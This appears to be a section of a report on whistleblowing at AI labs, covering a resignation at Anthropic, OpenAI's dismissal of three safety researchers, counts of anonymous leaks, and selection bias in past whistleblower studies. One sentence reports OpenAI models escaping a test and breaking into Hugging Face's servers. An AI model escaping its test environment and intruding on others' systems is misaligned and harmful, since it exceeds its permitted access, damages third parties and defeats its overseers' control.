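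Two of his colleagues backed some of his claims while still employed at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems.

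Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's account of the danger but did not accuse their employer of irresponsibility. Anthropic's leaders have often said that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee can say the same without contradicting them. Hubinger does not seem to have suffered for it. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) still described him as the company's alignment lead. His case is good evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic can publicly discuss extinction, but weaker evidence about an engineer like Dana, whose complaint is about one specific test result.

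Coxon's resignation is also ambiguous. He presumably gave up any unvested shares shortly before an expected stock market listing, so he was willing to lose money to speak. But he may have left because he thought he could not say these things as an employee, because he thought nobody would act on them, or because he no longer wanted to do the work. Only the first reason concerns retaliation.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

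OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it and the company confirmed it to reporters. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement from that day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three published an open letter on 8 October and that OpenAI defended its decision in a post on X the next day. That post was OpenAI's second public statement on the matter. If AIWI compares survey answers from before and after the dismissals, it should divide them at 1 October.

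OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed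 the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the materials and the policies. Both may be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. METR also doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of disclosure, because it is an outside organisation that the company had invited in. A survey that covered only disclosures to managers, regulators and journalists would miss conversations with evaluators like METR.

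The dismissals probably affected other staff whichever account is right. The three wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their evidence is second-hand and they are in a dispute with the company, but the effect they describe is plausible. An employee who talks to an outside evaluator every week, and knows only that three people lost their jobs over something similar, can't tell which sentence or file was the problem. She may stop sharing anything that a lawyer hasn't approved. A more precise explanation from OpenAI might have reassured her, but it could also have revealed confidential details or exposed the company to a lawsuit.

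All three had signed the July letter by name, but this doesn't show that OpenAI targeted signers. Only about 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed by name, by Trask's estimate, so the chance that three employees picked at random would all be signers is about 1 in 28,000. But people who worked on safety were much more likely to sign, and if half of them did, the chance for three safety staff would be one in eight. OpenAI had also endorsed the letter.

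### Anonymous disclosure

AIWI has collected six whistleblowing cases with named people and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. The named cases unfolded over years, some over most of a decade, while the anonymous ones all date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than public disclosure.

The counts don't establish this, though it may be true. AIWI chose these 22 cases from more than 70 that it reviewed, and the balance might be different among the others. It also counts cases rather than people. One named case covers Kokotajlo and the other "Right to Warn" signers, and one anonymous case covers more than 30 current and former xAI workers who reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material. Not all the cases come from frontier labs, as one named whistleblower worked at Tesla.

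OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. They may have had more problems or more frightened staff. Journalists may also have had better sources at both companies, or more interest in OpenAI. AIWI compiled the cases from public sources and did not contact the companies to corroborate them.

One of the OpenAI cases resembles Dana's complaint. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. They either thought it was better to go to a newspaper than to use the company's reporting system, or had already tried that system without success.

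#### Why leaks are hard to interpret

People who leak are willing to speak, but usually not by name. Leaks can therefore increase when staff become more afraid, because people who would have spoken openly do so anonymously instead, or when staff become bolder, because people who would have kept quiet begin to talk.

Leaks can rise whether staff become more or less afraid of retaliation. Suppose 100 people at a lab know about a serious problem. In an ordinary year, six raise it publicly under their own names, four leak it and 90 say nothing. If the lab then dismisses a prominent critic, the next year one person might speak openly, six might leak and 93 might stay silent. If the lab instead promises to protect critics and keeps its word, 14 might speak openly, six might leak and 80 might stay silent. Leaks rise from four to six in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an outsider would need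 to know how many people spoke openly and how many kept quiet, but nobody publishes the number who kept quiet.

Companies can also reduce leaks by making leakers easier to identify, so a fall in leaks is weak evidence that staff are content. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages, email and documents to identify which employees had seen the leaked information. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, including the models themselves, but such a tool can also identify employees who leak safety warnings.

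Mills reported in Axios in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when doing so was costly, and cited delays to the training of a recent model.

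Two dozen sources is a very small sample for an estimate, though it is a lot for a news story. If 26 of them were employees of the two companies, they would make up about 0.16% of the roughly 16,000 staff in Trask's figures. They can describe what colleagues say in meetings, but "many employees" is their impression, not a count. The article does show that people were still talking to reporters eight weeks after the OpenAI dismissals became public. Their anonymity doesn't prove that they feared retaliation over safety, since many companies forbid staff to talk to the press about anything without permission.

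### Thirty past whistleblowers

Whistleblowing has a longer record in other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They used interviews and news reports to fill in dozens of details about each case.

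Where details were missing, they give a range: the low end counts only the clear cases and the high end adds the unclear ones.

| | Clear cases out of 30 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 13 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 12 | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 4 | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 13 | 43–57% |

Fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up would be futile deterred people about equally often, so this sample is no evidence that retaliation is the main obstacle. Career harm was common, but whistleblowing helped the person's career in 17% to 30% of cases. Outcomes were also mixed in AIWI's six named cases. Three of the people founded organisations, while a former Tesla worker won two lawsuits and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

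The 13% figure is a poor guide to how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker sampled from lists of well-known people, and someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes well known. Of the four people in their sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it. In AIWI's collection, which includes unnamed sources in news stories, 16 of 22 cases (73%) are anonymous. Most of the difference between the two figures probably comes from where the researchers looked for cases.

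Relying on famous cases could also distort the retaliation figure. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 suffer retaliation. If journalists write about 10% of those 200, because dismissals are newsworthy, and 1% of the other 800, then 20 of the 28 famous cases involve retaliation. A researcher who studied only those 28 would get a rate of 71% when the true rate was 20%.

#### The people who stayed silent

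Everyone in the sample eventually spoke up, so their fears are limited evidence about people who didn't. Suppose 1,000 people witness wrongdoing, and 600 are afraid of retaliation while 400 are not. If 1% of the frightened people and 6% of the others speak up, six of the 30 whistleblowers will have been afraid. A study of those 30 would therefore put the share who were afraid at 20%, when among the 970 silent witnesses it was 61%.

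The bias could also go the other way. People about to blow the whistle have more reason to think about retaliation than colleagues who never considered doing so, so they might report more fear. The same problem applies to survey volunteers, to a lesser degree.

Beri and Baker tried to collect information about colleagues who had known of the wrongdoing and said nothing, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish separately. To find out whether fear kept those colleagues silent, researchers would need to compare them with whistleblowers who had seen the same thing. A lab could do this after a known incident by surveying everyone who had access to the relevant test results.

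### Who can afford to dissent

Some researchers may be too valuable to punish. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of scientists who openly challenge their executives. Pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, some with favourable vesting schedules. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people.

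If a critic's posts cause $5 million worth of damage, a company has a financial reason to tolerate them from a scientist who would cost $100 million to replace and might join a competitor. By the same reasoning, it could dismiss a recruiter who wrote the same posts and would cost $50,000 to replace. Wealth also makes retaliation easier to withstand. The roughly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk was 85% of his family's net worth, whereas a scientist with $50 million in the bank could lose far more and still live comfortably.

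Curi reports some signs that researchers influenced OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI says its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash against AI, so the researchers may be claiming too much credit.

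Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, appear in the July 2026 list as Anthropic staff, which suggests that researchers who criticise one lab can sometimes find work at another. Someone who criticises all of them, as Coxon came close to doing, may have fewer places to apply.

The OpenAI dismissals show that a technical job at a leading lab does not guarantee protection from dismissal. They also suggest that what a researcher does may matter as much as how hard they are to replace. OpenAI tolerated public criticism of its president's donations but dismissed three people over what it described as the handling of sensitive information. A star researcher may be free to say that AI could kill everyone but not to send a document to an outside evaluator. Surveys should ask separately about voicing concerns and sharing documents.

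Junior staff can also speak openly when the message is safe. Recruiters and account executives signed the July letter under their own names, but their companies had endorsed it. Junior staff have less bargaining power when a complaint embarrasses their employer. The xAI workers who reported abusive images were data annotators, whom companies can replace much more easily than leading scientists. Their disclosures reached the public anonymously.

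Marks wrote that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may be right, since senior people see more. But they can also voice concern more safely, and a junior engineer who was afraid to speak up would look unconcerned to him. A survey of willingness to raise concerns should therefore report results by seniority and include contractors.
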